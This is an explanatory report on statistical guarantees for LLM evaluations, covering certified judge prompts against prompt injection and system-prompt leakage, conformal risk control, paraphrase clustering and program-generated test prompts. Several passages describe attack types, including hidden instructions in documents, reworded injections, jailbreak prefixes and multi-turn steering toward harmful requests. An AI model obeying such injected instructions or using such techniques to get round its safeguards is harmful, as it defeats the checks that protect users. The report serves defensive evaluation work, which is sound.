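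If a filter outputs a score, a company can adjust the score above which it blocks. But many commercial models return only text, without probabilities, so the company can adjust only the system prompt.

Their simpler method, Certified Prompt Search (CPS), uses a fixed pool of prompts. It splits the data at random into three parts: 20% for writing prompts, 60% for certifying them and 20% for a final test. An automatic prompt optimiser writes 20 prompts, each from a different resample of the first part. CPS then counts the attacks that each prompt misses in the second part, calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its miss rate with failure probability δ/20, and keeps the prompts whose limit is at most α. It picks the remaining prompt that allows the most harmless cases. The optimiser never uses the second part, so the pool is fixed before certification and Learn then Test applies directly.

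Jawad and colleagues used four datasets. Two contain prompt injections, which are attempts to override an AI system's instructions. In the other two, the judge checks a model's replies, and an "attack" is a reply the judge should block.

| Dataset | What the judge should block | Attacks for writing prompts | Attacks for certifying | Attacks in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in documents | 301 | 903 | 294 |
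| Deepset | Override attempts in users' messages | 58 | 149 | 55 |
| System-prompt leakage | Replies that reveal a confidential system prompt | 53 | 140 | 52 |
| Sensitive information | Replies that disclose private data | 299 | 889 | 306 |

With δ set to 0.10, each of the 20 tests in CPS has a failure probability of 0.005. At a limit of 10%, a prompt passes on BIPIA if it misses at most about 7.4% of the 903 attacks. On Deepset, it may miss only 5 of 149, or 3.4%, so the smaller sample rules out prompts that would pass with more data.

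CPS also gives a weak guarantee about harmless cases. The chosen prompt's true rate of allowing them is within 11.6 percentage points of the best certified prompt's rate on BIPIA and within 22 points on Deepset, with a further 10% chance that the guarantee fails.

### Writing new prompts in response to test results

If none of the 20 prompts passes, rewriting the most promising ones and testing them again on the same data invalidates the usual guarantee. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that standard tests assume the analyst chose the hypotheses before seeing the data. A rewriter that learns which attacks a prompt missed could add a rule for each. The new prompt would block every attack in the sample, but might do no better on new ones.

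Correcting for the number of prompts tested is not enough, because the rewriter would have written different prompts for a different sample. One remedy is to correct for every prompt that could have come up. Suppose a company tests 20 prompts one at a time, and the rewriter learns only whether each one passed. With any randomness unrelated to the test data held fixed, there are two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts and 524,288 possible twentieth prompts, for a total of 1,048,575 across all 20 tests. With δ = 0.05, the zero-exceedance sample for ε = 5% is then 329 queries, compared with 117 for 20 prompts fixed in advance.

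The required sample size depends on how much feedback the rewriter receives. If it receives the exact number of failures each time, the required sample rises to about 3,000. If it receives the list of queries that failed, the number of possible prompts grows too fast for a larger sample to offset, and this argument gives no guarantee at any sample size. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) derives guarantees from a related argument based on description length, roughly the number of bits needed to record what the analyst has learned.

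A reusable holdout is a dataset that an analyst can consult repeatedly because a procedure limits what each answer reveals. Jawad and colleagues use one in their second method, CRISP. In each round, a language model rewrites up to two prompts: a certified prompt that blocks too many harmless cases and an uncertified prompt that misses too many attacks. The model receives examples only from the first part of the data. Each new prompt then goes through Guess-and-Check, a procedure from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019).

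1. Guess: calculate an upper limit on the missed-attack rate from the first part of the data. If it is above α, reject the prompt without consulting the certification data.
2. Check: otherwise, calculate the same kind of limit from the certification data. If the first limit is the higher of the two, release it as the certified bound. The search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, release the missed-attack rate on the certification data, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus a margin. If no grid is coarse enough to restrict the information and fine enough to give a valid bound, stop the search.

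Meeting the first limit alone would prove nothing, because the rewriter had access to those attacks and may have fitted the prompt to them. The check detects such overfitting while revealing little about the certification data.

Guess-and-Check divides δ among all the possible histories of the search. After i checks, of which f failed, the next one has a failure probability of

β = δ × cᵢ × c_f / ν, with cⱼ = 6 / (π²(j + 1)²)

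Here ν is the number of ways to place the f failures among the i checks, multiplied by the number of rounded values that could have been released at each failure. The cⱼ sum to 1, so the β values for all possible histories sum to at most δ.

This freedom makes later checks stricter. With δ = 0.10, the first check has β = 0.037, but the twentieth has only about 0.00009, even if no earlier check has failed. Each of the 20 tests in CPS has β = 0.005. On Deepset, the guess stage uses only 58 attacks. At a limit of 10%, even a prompt that blocks all 58 can pass this stage only if fewer than four checks came before it, so CRISP can certify at most four prompts on this dataset.

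### How the certified prompts performed

The table gives the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless cases allowed in the final test. "None" means no prompt could be certified.

| Judge and dataset | Method | α = 10% | α = 20% | α = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, BIPIA | CPS | 6% / 84% | 12% / 86% | 25% / 88% |
| | CRISP | 2% / 58% | 11% / 86% | 20% / 86% |
| GPT-4o mini, Deepset | CPS | None | 5% / 97% | 16% / 96% |
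| | CRISP | 2% / 83% | 13% / 95% | 11% / 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, BIPIA | CPS | None | None | 17% / 86% |
| | CRISP | 1% / 78% | 14% / 85% | 18% / 89% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Deepset | CPS | None | 9% / 99% | 15% / 100% |
| | CRISP | 4% / 94% | 5% / 99% | 9% / 100% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit. The original, unoptimised prompt missed 60% of BIPIA attacks with GPT-4o mini and 38% with GPT-5.4 mini. Prompts from optimisers that target only average accuracy missed between 15% and 40%, depending on the optimiser and the judge.

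CPS found no certifiable prompt in four of the twelve settings. On Deepset this happened only at the 10% limit, where the small sample makes the test very strict. On BIPIA with GPT-5.4 mini, the sample was large, but the prompts in the pool missed too many attacks. None passed at the 20% limit, so all 20 prompts must have missed more than about 16% of the attacks in the certification data.

CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve settings, but it was not always the better method. With GPT-4o mini on BIPIA at the 10% limit, its prompt blocked 42% of harmless cases, while the CPS prompt blocked 16%. A company could reasonably try a fixed pool first and turn to adaptive search if nothing passes. It would then need fresh certification data for the second attempt, or have to split δ between the two attempts.

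Jawad and colleagues tested only a limit of 30% on the two datasets of model replies. CRISP missed 8% of system-prompt leaks, compared with 21% for CPS, but it also blocked more harmless replies, allowing only 60% of them compared with 78% for CPS. For disclosures of private data, CRISP missed 22% and CPS missed 15%.

Jawad and colleagues repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of BIPIA, because a single split is weak evidence of how often certification goes wrong. With a limit of 20% of attacks missed, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits. The certified prompt stayed within the limit on the test attacks every time, missing 9% on average. With a limit of 30%, CRISP certified a prompt in all 50 splits, and the prompt again stayed within the limit every time, missing 15% on average. The guarantee is only for a 90% success rate, so the method is cautious, and the prompts it chooses typically miss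 about half as many attacks as the limit allows. The 50 splits are not independent trials, because they came from the same pool of examples.

The guarantee covers attacks drawn at random and tried once, but real attackers can reword an attack and try again. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, Jawad and colleagues gave an attacker up to 100 variants of each of 30 BIPIA attacks and counted an attack as missed if any variant got through. CRISP's prompt for the 10% limit missed at most 7%, whereas prompts from two ordinary optimisers missed 80%. This is encouraging, but 7% of 30 attacks is two, so the true rate could be as high as 19.5% at 95% confidence. The same CRISP prompt also blocked 42% of harmless cases, so part of its resistance may come from blocking a lot of inputs, harmful or not.

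### Adjusting an output threshold instead

A company that can score replies automatically can keep its system prompt and withhold replies with high scores. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) chooses the score threshold so that the CVaR or a quantile of human toxicity ratings stays below a limit. The chatbot generates replies until one has a machine score below the threshold. The method allows the machine scores to disagree with the human ratings, because it sets the threshold using a sample of replies that people have rated.

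Choosing a threshold requires no correction for the number of settings tried because thresholds, unlike system prompts, have a natural order. Raising the threshold can only let through more replies, so the worst human rating among the permitted replies can only rise. The evaluator starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it until the upper bound on the risk exceeds the limit. As in fixed sequence testing, the evaluator makes a mistake only if the bound is wrong at one particular setting.

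Chen and colleagues' main guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. They also give more conservative finite-sample versions based on the DKW and Berk–Jones bands. They tested all three on Llama 2 7B with 10,000 prompts, using 60% to set the threshold. All three kept the CVaR within its limit on the remaining prompts, and the large-sample version required the fewest generated replies. The experiment simulated human ratings with a standard toxicity model and took the machine scores from a deliberately biased copy of it, so it does not show how the methods perform with real human ratings.

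Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extend conformal risk control from the expected loss to the CVaR. For a cut-off t fixed in advance and losses between 0 and 1, they choose the least cautious setting at which

t + [(sum of the amounts by which the n losses exceed t) + (1 − t)] / [(1 − β)(n + 1)] ≤ α

As in the original method, the 1 − t term represents the next loss at its worst possible value. To keep the 95% CVaR below 0.10, an evaluator needs at least 199 draws, even if every observed loss is zero. The method requires exchangeable losses that only increase or only decrease as the setting changes. Yeh and colleagues tested it on the financial risk of operating a battery and tested the expected-loss version on tumour images, but they tested neither on language models.

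### Conditions on the certificate

A company may find that no candidate passes. Zollo and colleagues ran into a similar problem when using Llama 2 7B to summarise news articles. The losses were between 0.80 and 0.85, and the bounds on the tail were too close to 1 to be of much use. In such cases, they suggest improving the model before deployment. Relaxing the limit after seeing the results would be another form of adaptive testing, unless the evaluator had planned for several limits or used a band that covers them all.

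The certificate also covers only what the loss measures. In the summarisation tasks, the loss was based on ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can miss errors of meaning. In the chatbot experiment, the toxicity model was given only the replies, not the queries. Zollo and colleagues give an example in which the chatbot politely offers to help with a request to harm a large number of people. That reply could easily get a low toxicity score because it contains no offensive language. A certified limit on toxicity therefore does not limit how often the chatbot assists with crimes.

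Any change to the model ends the guarantee, including an unannounced update by the provider. Jawad and colleagues add that a new mix of attacks or users can also invalidate it. Their results apply only to judges that always give the same answer to the same input.

Zollo and colleagues stress that their bounds give no guarantee for any individual user. If up to 7.5% of replies may exceed the toxicity limit, all the replies that do could go to the same small group, such as people who write in a particular dialect. An evaluator who knows which group each test query comes from can bound the difference in median loss between groups, but that bound does not protect each person within a group.

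## Guarantees when both the questions and their wording vary

Evaluators who want a claim to cover both what users ask and how they phrase it often collect questions and write several wordings of each. 100 questions with 25 wordings each give 2,500 prompts, but these prompts are not independent draws. A model that fails on a question in one wording will probably fail on it in others, so another wording of the same question adds less information than a new question would.

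### What 2,500 clustered prompts are worth

Let σ² be the variance of the loss on a random wording of a random question, and let ρ be the correlation between the losses on two wordings of the same question. With k questions and m wordings of each, the variance of the average loss is

σ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (km)

because each loss is correlated with the m − 1 others from its question. For km independent prompts, the variance would be σ²/(km). The clustered sample therefore estimates the average as precisely as

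km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts would. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size.

With ρ = 0.5, the 2,500 prompts have an effective sample size of 2,500/13, or about 192. If the model fails on 10% of prompts, the standard error of the measured failure rate is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for 2,500 independent prompts. Adding more wordings hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed k/ρ, which is 200 here. Two wordings per question give an effective sample size of 133 and five give 167, so an evaluator who only wants the average gains little from using more than five.

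A correlation of 0.5 between scores on two wordings of the same question is realistic. For right-or-wrong scores, the correlation is ρ = 1 − d/(2p(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy and d is the chance that exactly one of the two replies is correct. Faghih and colleagues measured d at 17.2% for Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, which gives a ρ of 0.66 if the accuracy is 50% and 0.46 if it is 80%.

Clustering causes larger errors in claims about the tail. Suppose none of the 2,500 prompts fails. An evaluator who treats them as independent would apply the zero-exceedance rule with n = 2,500 and report, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.12% of prompts fail. But if slightly more than 0.12% of questions fail in every wording and the rest never fail, a sample of 100 questions will include no failing ones 89% of the time. So 89% of evaluators would report a false bound, instead of the intended 5%.

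Putting the effective sample size into the rule does not solve the problem, because the evaluator has to estimate ρ from the same data. If nothing fails, all the scores are equal and the evaluator cannot estimate ρ.

### Two valid repairs

The simplest fix is to keep one randomly chosen wording per question. The 100 remaining losses are independent draws from the population of random questions in random wordings, so all the earlier bounds apply to them. If none of the 100 fails, the evaluator can report that at most 2.95% of prompts fail.

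Alternatively, the evaluator can keep all the data and treat the question as the unit. Each question gets a single number, such as its worst loss over the 25 wordings or the share of wordings that fail, and the bounds apply to those 100 numbers. If two of the 100 questions fail in at least one wording, then with 95% confidence at most 6.2% of all questions would fail in at least one of 25 fresh wordings. This bound is specific to 25 wordings, since a test with 50 would find more failures.

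This second repair works if the evaluator draws the questions independently and uses the same procedure to produce each question's wordings. The wordings of a question can depend on one another, as paraphrases generated in a single reply do.

If no prompt fails, the upper bound on the failure rate for a user who phrases a question once is 2.95%, whether each question is tested with one wording or 25. The extra wordings do not tighten the bound because, in the least favourable population, each question fails under every wording or under none. The table compares four ways of allocating 2,500 model calls.

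| Questions | Wordings of each | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.5 | Limit on the failure rate if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.12% |
| 500 | 5 | 833 | 0.60% |
| 100 | 25 | 192 | 2.95% |
| 20 | 125 | 40 | 13.9% |

New questions usually take more work to produce than paraphrases because someone has to supply the correct answers. When questions are plentiful, though, the best use of model calls is to test one wording of each, unless the evaluator wants to measure performance on each question's worst wording.

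If the evaluator applies the same 25 templates to every question, the losses are also correlated across questions, because a bad template raises the loss on all of them. Treating the question as the sampling unit then supports a claim about only those 25 templates. For a claim about templates in general using one wording per question, the evaluator has to draw a new template for each question.

### A new question, or a new wording of an old one

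The same problem arises in medicine when researchers measure each patient several times. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) extends conformal prediction to such data. It distinguishes predicting a measurement on a new patient from predicting another measurement on a patient already in the study. For prompts, the first task corresponds to a new question and the second to a new wording of an old question.

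For a new question, one of their methods draws one observation per group, as in the first repair above. The result depends heavily on which observations are drawn. On a single simulated dataset with 100 groups of 100 observations, the upper end of a 90% prediction interval varied between 1.5 and 3.5 across repeated draws. They therefore also proposed averaging over many draws, but could prove only that the error rate stays below 2α, where α is the intended rate.

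*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) proved the full guarantee for this averaging method, provided the group sizes are exchangeable too. The paper's own method, hierarchical conformal prediction, avoids random draws. It gives each of the k questions a weight of 1/(k + 1), divides that weight equally among the question's wordings, and assigns the remaining 1/(k + 1) to an infinite loss that represents the new question. The limit is the smallest loss at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. A random wording of a new question then has a loss above the limit with probability at most α.

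With 100 questions, 25 wordings of each and α = 5%, this limit is the 102nd worst of the 2,500 losses. Any limit at the 5% level requires at least 19 questions, however many wordings each has.

Ignoring the clusters would do little harm here. Ordinary conformal prediction would use the 125th worst loss as its limit, and a result from Lee and colleagues implies that the next loss stays within that limit at least 94.1% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Clustering mostly makes samples differ more from one another. This barely affects the conformal guarantee, which averages over samples, but it greatly affects the zero-exceedance rule.

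The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the losses above the limit could all come from a few questions. Lee and colleagues give a second method that partly rules this out. The first method bounds the average, over questions, of the share of a question's wordings whose loss exceeds the limit, keeping it at or below α. The second keeps the average of the square of this share at or below α². With α = 5%, the first method allows up to 10% of questions to exceed the limit in at least half of their wordings, while the second allows at most 1%.

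The second method uses pairs of wordings. If a share a of a question's wordings have losses above the limit, two independent wordings both do with probability a², so the smaller of their two losses is above the limit with that same probability. The method needs a much larger sample because it uses the 99.75% quantile of these smaller losses instead of a 95% quantile. This requires at least 399 questions with two or more wordings each.

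For a new wording of a question already tested, the evaluator can apply ordinary conformal prediction to that question's results alone. After 25 exchangeable wordings, the next one is worse than all of them with probability at most 1/26, or 3.8%. After four wordings, the bound is 20%. Dunn and colleagues also use data from the other groups (here, questions) to make the prediction more precise, but each group still needs about 20 observations of its own for an error rate of 5%.

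*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) covers the intermediate case, where the evaluator has tried only a few wordings of the question of interest. Suppose the evaluator has tried four wordings of that question and 25 wordings of each of 100 other questions. The evaluator cannot simply add the four to the rest of the data, because a group of four is not exchangeable with groups of 25. The method therefore picks one of the other questions at random, removes it from the data, and gives its group size to the question of interest. That question now counts as having 25 wordings, and the method treats the 21 unseen ones as infinitely bad.

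The method estimates the question's typical loss from two of its four known losses, and does the same for every other question using its first two wordings. It then uses the other questions to measure how far the losses on further wordings tend to be from these estimates. The loss on a new wording falls outside the resulting range with probability at most α, again on average over questions. The proof assumes that the number of wordings of a question is unrelated to how the model does on it. Writing more paraphrases of the questions that look troublesome would violate this assumption.

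### Prediction sets from several paraphrases

Most applications of conformal prediction to language models produce a set of possible answers instead of a limit on the loss. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) builds such sets for multiple-choice questions. The sets are meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time and to change little when someone rewords the question.

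1. A language model writes six paraphrases of the question.
2. For each paraphrase, a small classifier converts the tested model's internal state into a probability for each answer option.
3. One minus this probability is the option's score. The method combines the six scores by their mean, by a weighted mean that favours paraphrases close to the input, or by their maximum, the "worst case".
4. The prediction set contains every option whose combined score is below a cut-off. The cut-off comes from calibration questions with known answers, about 90% of which have a right answer that scores below it.

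Each dataset had 10,000 six-option questions, of which Xin and colleagues used 3,000 for calibration and another 3,000 for testing. When they reworded no questions, or reworded all of them by the same procedure, the calibration and test questions were exchangeable, so the usual guarantee applied. When they reworded only the test questions, the guarantee no longer applied automatically. This last setting resembles a company that calibrates on benchmark questions and then meets users who phrase things differently.

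The table shows how often the set contained the right answer, followed by the average number of options in the set, for Qwen3-8B with the mean score. The paper has three conflicting sets of results for the setting where only the test questions were reworded.

| Dataset | No rewording | All reworded | Test only, main comparison | Test only, component analysis | Test only, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
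| MMLU | 90.9% / 2.05 | 89.9% / 2.19 | 92.1% / 2.26 | 87.1% / 1.85 | 85.5% |
| CosmosQA | 91.3% / 1.25 | 91.5% / 1.25 | 92.2% / 1.31 | 90.1% / 1.12 | 89.1% |
| HellaSwag | 90.5% / 1.44 | 90.2% / 1.37 | 93.2% / 1.56 | 89.1% / 1.28 | 89.5% |
| HaluDial | 92.7% / 1.55 | 90.4% / 1.36 | 95.9% / 1.70 | 89.7% / 1.36 | 87.6% |
| HaluSum | 95.1% / 1.00 | 90.5% / 1.08 | 94.2% / 1.00 | 94.1% / 1.00 | 93.1% |

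The figures for HaluSum are high because the classifier's first choice is right about 94% of the time on that dataset and the procedure never returns an empty set.

The sets are much smaller than those from the tested model's own probabilities, mostly because of the classifier. When only the test questions were reworded, sets based on the model's raw probabilities for a single wording averaged 2.89 options across the five datasets. A classifier trained only on original wordings reduced this to 1.37, training on paraphrases to 1.36, and averaging over six paraphrases to 1.33. Averaging also made the sets more stable, with about 16% fewer options entering or leaving the set when a question was reworded. However, writing the paraphrases is slow. For MMLU questions handled one at a time, the full method took about 1.6 seconds per question, compared with 0.02 seconds for a single pass through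 the model.

The worst-case score is more cautious than the mean. Both were tested on seven datasets, with only the test questions reworded and with cut-offs that varied between groups of similar questions. The worst-case score's sets included the right answer 93.0% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the mean, and were roughly 5% to 15% larger. The score accounts for the worst of six generated paraphrases, so it does not protect against a worse one outside those six.

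### How plausible the closedness assumption is

To extend the guarantee to reworded test questions, Xin and colleagues assume "distributional closedness", meaning that a random paraphrase of a paraphrase has the same distribution as a random paraphrase of the original. The method scores only the six paraphrases it generates from a question's input wording, not the input wording itself. These are paraphrases of the original for a calibration question, and paraphrases of a paraphrase for a reworded test question. If the two have the same distribution, the scores are exchangeable again and the 90% guarantee holds. The proof covers the mean and the maximum, but not the weighted mean as tested, because its weights also depend on the input wording.

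The assumption cannot hold exactly for a generator that never returns its own input, and Xin and colleagues discard paraphrases identical to the question. Given "What is the capital of France?", such a generator could return "Which city serves as France's capital?" but never the original question. This discrepancy may be tiny if the generator has thousands of paraphrases to choose from. A larger one could arise if each successive rewording moves further from the original phrasing.

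Xin and colleagues also prove a version for approximate closedness. Let ε be the average total variation distance between the two paraphrase distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions. With m paraphrases per question, coverage changes by at most mε. With six paraphrases, ε must be below 0.84% for a 90% coverage guarantee to fall no further than 85%. Verifying such a small distance between two distributions over sentences would be very hard.

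Their similarity measurements indirectly test closedness. If it holds, paraphrases of the original and paraphrases of its rewording should be equally similar to the original on average. When Qwen3-8B wrote the paraphrases, average similarity on CosmosQA was 0.81 for paraphrases of the original and 0.82 for paraphrases of the rewording, with no sign of drift. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote them, similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.70 on CosmosQA and from 0.81 to 0.61 on a set of medical questions, so the Llama pipeline appears to clearly violate the assumption. With Llama's paraphrases, the sets still contained the right answer 90.0% of the time on CosmosQA and 90.3% on HellaSwag. Closedness is sufficient but not necessary for the guarantee, because coverage changes only if rewording moves right answers across the cut-off.

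In the three-run analysis on MMLU, rewording pushed 4.5% of right answers above the cut-off, and coverage fell to 85.5%. With 3,000 test questions and 3,000 for calibration, chance would typically shift coverage by less than a percentage point, so the guarantee failed there. This may be partly because the theorem assumes a single rewording procedure, whereas Xin and colleagues used one to reword the test questions and another to generate the six paraphrases. They say that their theory does not establish closedness for this pipeline.

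Real users differ from a paraphrasing model more than two paraphrasing procedures differ from each other. A company with logs of real queries would do better to label some of them and calibrate on those, which makes the assumption unnecessary.

*Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) also scores each answer over several paraphrases, but it uses the variation between paraphrases that a mean discards. Suppose one option ranks second in all 30 paraphrases of a question, while another ranks first in eight and last in 22. The method counts how often each option is among the top one, the top two and so on. It converts these frequencies into a single score that favours options with consistently high ranks, and then calibrates as usual.

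The coverage guarantee again requires the calibration and test questions to be exchangeable. Zeng and colleagues have no counterpart to closedness, so their guarantee does not cover a test where only the test questions have been reworded. They also prove that their sets are smaller on average than standard ones. However, the theorem assumes that wrong answers whose scores have a "moderately small" variance are no more likely to enter the set than under the standard method, which is much of what an evaluator would want to establish.

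### Separating wording from chance

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of wording and chance for judge models, which are language models that compare two candidate replies and pick the better one. It describes two judges that each choose candidate A half the time. One is equally likely to choose A or B under every wording of its instructions. The other always chooses A under half of the wordings and B under the rest. An evaluator who calls each judge only once per wording cannot tell them apart.

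They measure the effect of wording by the average squared distance between the verdict probabilities under each wording and the average verdict probabilities over all wordings. For two possible verdicts, this is 0 for the first judge and 0.5 for the second. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from a few calls, and chance makes the estimates differ even when the true probabilities are equal. With K wordings, two orders of presenting the candidates, and R calls for each combination, the usual estimate is too high on average by

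(K − 1) / (2KR) × (the chance that two calls with the same wording and order disagree)

The excess arises because squaring an observed frequency in effect counts each call as agreeing with itself. Feng and colleagues remove it by counting agreement only between different calls, which requires at least two calls per combination. As a check, they gave Qwen identical inputs under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per combination, the usual estimate was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005.

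The correction matters most when the evaluator changes the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The temperature of Qwen3.6-27B was lowered from 1 to 0 in a test with 48 wordings and four calls per combination.

| Temperature | Chance that two identical calls disagree | Wording effect, usual estimate | Wording effect, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
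| 0 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.054 |

The usual estimate didn't change, because the fall in noise happened to cancel the rise in the wording effect. The corrected estimate grew almost fivefold. At a low temperature, the judge nearly always picks whichever answer it slightly prefers under a given wording, which may be A under one wording and B under another. A low temperature therefore makes a judge repeatable but not robust to rewording, and can make it depend more on the wording.

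This increase is estimated at 0.043, but the original distribution-free interval runs from −0.057 to 0.126, so it doesn't exclude a decrease. The interval is wide because it rests on only four calls per combination and has to hold for every possible set of verdict probabilities, including those that make the estimate vary most. It also has to hold at the same time as the intervals for three other comparisons. An interval that uses the variance estimated from the data runs from 0.036 to 0.049, but its 95% coverage is approximate. After doubling the number of calls, Feng and colleagues obtained a distribution-free interval from 0.008 to 0.080. They chose that analysis after seeing the data, but an independent replication they had planned in advance also found an increase.

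All of these intervals treat the questions and wordings as fixed, so they describe only the uncertainty from repeated calls and give no guarantee for a 49th wording. However, Feng and colleagues found increases in separate tests on 320 new items and on 24 new wordings, which is evidence that the result holds more generally.

### Filling in the grid with a model

The number of model calls grows quickly when every question is tested with every wording. The temperature experiment took 49,920 calls per judge for only 40 items. Maia Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval to estimate the scores of a large pool of templates from less than 5% of the combinations of template and question.

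PromptEval uses a model from educational testing, where examiners compare students who answered different questions. Each template i has a quality θᵢ and each question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

With θ = 1, a template gets an easy question (β = −1) right 88% of the time and a hard one (β = 1) 50% of the time. With θ = 0, the figures are 73% and 27%. The procedure has four steps.

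1. Choose which combinations to run, so that every template and every question comes up about equally often.
2. Fit the qualities and difficulties to the observed answers. They can be separate numbers for each template and question, or functions of known features, such as a numerical representation of the template's text.
3. Estimate each template's score by using the observed answers where they exist and the predicted probabilities everywhere else.
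4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the quantiles.

Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate estimates of performance quantiles over 100 templates on MMLU, using the number of calls needed to run two templates in full, or 2% of the grid. They also prove that the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the numbers of templates and questions grow.

Low quantiles are the hardest to estimate this way. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a 2% budget gives each template 20 answers. For templates that are right 80% of the time, the raw average of 20 answers has a standard error of 9 points. Even if all 100 templates were equally good, the fifth-lowest raw average would be roughly 15 points too low. Fitting a separate quality for each template corrects for which questions it received, but leaves much of this noise. Predicting quality from features reduces the noise by treating similar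 templates alike, but it can overestimate a bad template that resembles good ones. If a template fails on every question but has nearly the same features as templates that score 80%, and its 20 wrong answers barely change the fit, its estimated score will be about 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 0.80, or 78%.

A distribution-free bound has to hold even for a population that contains such a template. PromptEval's guarantee holds only if the fitted model is correct, and it is asymptotic, so it gives no failure probability δ for a finite sample. The fitted model also implies that the template with the lowest θ is the worst one for every question, which Sadrieh's question-by-question comparison of templates contradicts. PromptEval is therefore unsuited to estimating a language model's performance on the worst wording of each question, even where it estimates template averages well.

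PromptEval's quantiles also describe only the given pool of templates. To apply the zero-exceedance rule to a larger population of templates, the evaluator would have to draw the 100 templates independently from that population and run each on the whole benchmark, because PromptEval's estimates cannot replace the full scores. It takes less compute to use PromptEval to find a few templates that look bad and run only those on fresh questions. This can confirm that a template is bad, but it gives no assurance about the templates with high estimated scores.

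## Certificates for prompt distributions written out as programs

Statistical bounds require independent draws from a known population of prompts, which evaluators rarely have. Some researchers create the population by writing a program that generates random prompts. The population is then every prompt the program can produce, weighted by the probability of producing it, and each run gives an independent draw.

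In *Lumos* (2025, revised 2026), Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues introduce a programming language for writing such programs, which they call specifications. Gagandeep Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, co-wrote this and every other paper on certificates in this section.

### From a graph to an interval

One of the programs tests medical knowledge using PrimeKG, a network of over 100,000 items, such as drugs and diseases, with labelled links between them.

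1. Draw a drug at random, then a disease that it treats and a disease for which it is contraindicated, meaning that it could harm the patient. The program might draw metoprolol, hypertension and asthma.
2. Put the names of the diseases into a template: "Which drug treats hypertension and is contraindicated for asthma?" If an item has several names, pick one at random.
3. Add background text about all three items and four answer options, of which only one is right.
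4. Send the prompt to the model. A judge, in this case a simple text-matching rule, records whether the reply picks the right drug.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a correct answer.

The right answer comes from the network, so nobody has to label the questions. This removes the main reason to prefer extra wordings of the same question over new questions.

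For the draws to be independent, Chaudhary and colleagues require that external tools, such as the judge, carry nothing over from one run to the next and behave the same way throughout. A judge that still had earlier replies in its context would break the first requirement, and one that its provider updated halfway through would break the second. The interval is also based on the judge's verdicts, so the certificate will be too favourable if the judge misses some bad replies.

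### The earlier certificates

Researchers had previously built certificates of this kind one property at a time. Lumos expresses them in a common form.

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, bound the probability that a model treats demographic groups alike. Each observation is a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as a male or a female engineer. The program puts the same random prefix before every prompt in the set, and a bias detector compares the replies. The prefixes are random strings of tokens (the word fragments that models read), mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to get around safety training), or jailbreaks with small changes to their internal numerical representation, a method that works only on open models. The base prompts came from two datasets, BOLD for gender and DecodingTrust for race, according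 to Siebel School's *Keeping chatbots free of biases*. Both kinds of jailbreak prefix easily drew biased replies from safety-trained models, and larger models were not consistently fairer.

*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) tests reading comprehension by generating questions whose answers require following several links in a network. The prompt includes the text needed to answer, but the program may shuffle it and add a distractor, a passage about an item that a careless reader could mistake for the next step. The paper has nine specifications for the medical network PrimeKG, each covering one pattern of medical reasoning, and 50 for a network built from Wikipedia, each covering questions that start from one entity. Larger models did better, and shuffling and distractors consistently lowered performance. The newest models tested were from the GPT-4o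 and Gemini 1.5 generation. Each specification gets its own confidence interval, so if the 50 Wikipedia intervals are each at 95% confidence, two or three could be wrong. The published version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), also counts synonyms as realistic noise.

Chengxiao Wang and colleagues (2025) certify whole conversations. As Chaudhary and colleagues describe the method, the program moves through a network of questions that invite harmful answers, with links between questions of similar meaning. It starts at a random question and follows links to new ones, and a conversation passes only if every reply is safe. If each of three replies had an independent 2% chance of being harmful, 5.9% of conversations would fail, so a certificate for conversations is not comparable with one for single prompts. In an adaptive version,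 the program moves closer to a target request after the model complies and further away after it refuses. The turns within a conversation then depend on each other, but the interval only requires separate conversations to be independent, and they still are.

Lumos includes a small example network of seven questions about buying illegal drugs, with eight links between them. The network allows only 22 three-question conversations, so an evaluator could try them all and find the worst one, although randomness in the replies would leave some uncertainty. The networks used for real certificates have thousands of questions.

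Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) apply the approach to AI agents that choose among software tools. They certify the probability that the agent selects a correct tool.

### Driving scenes

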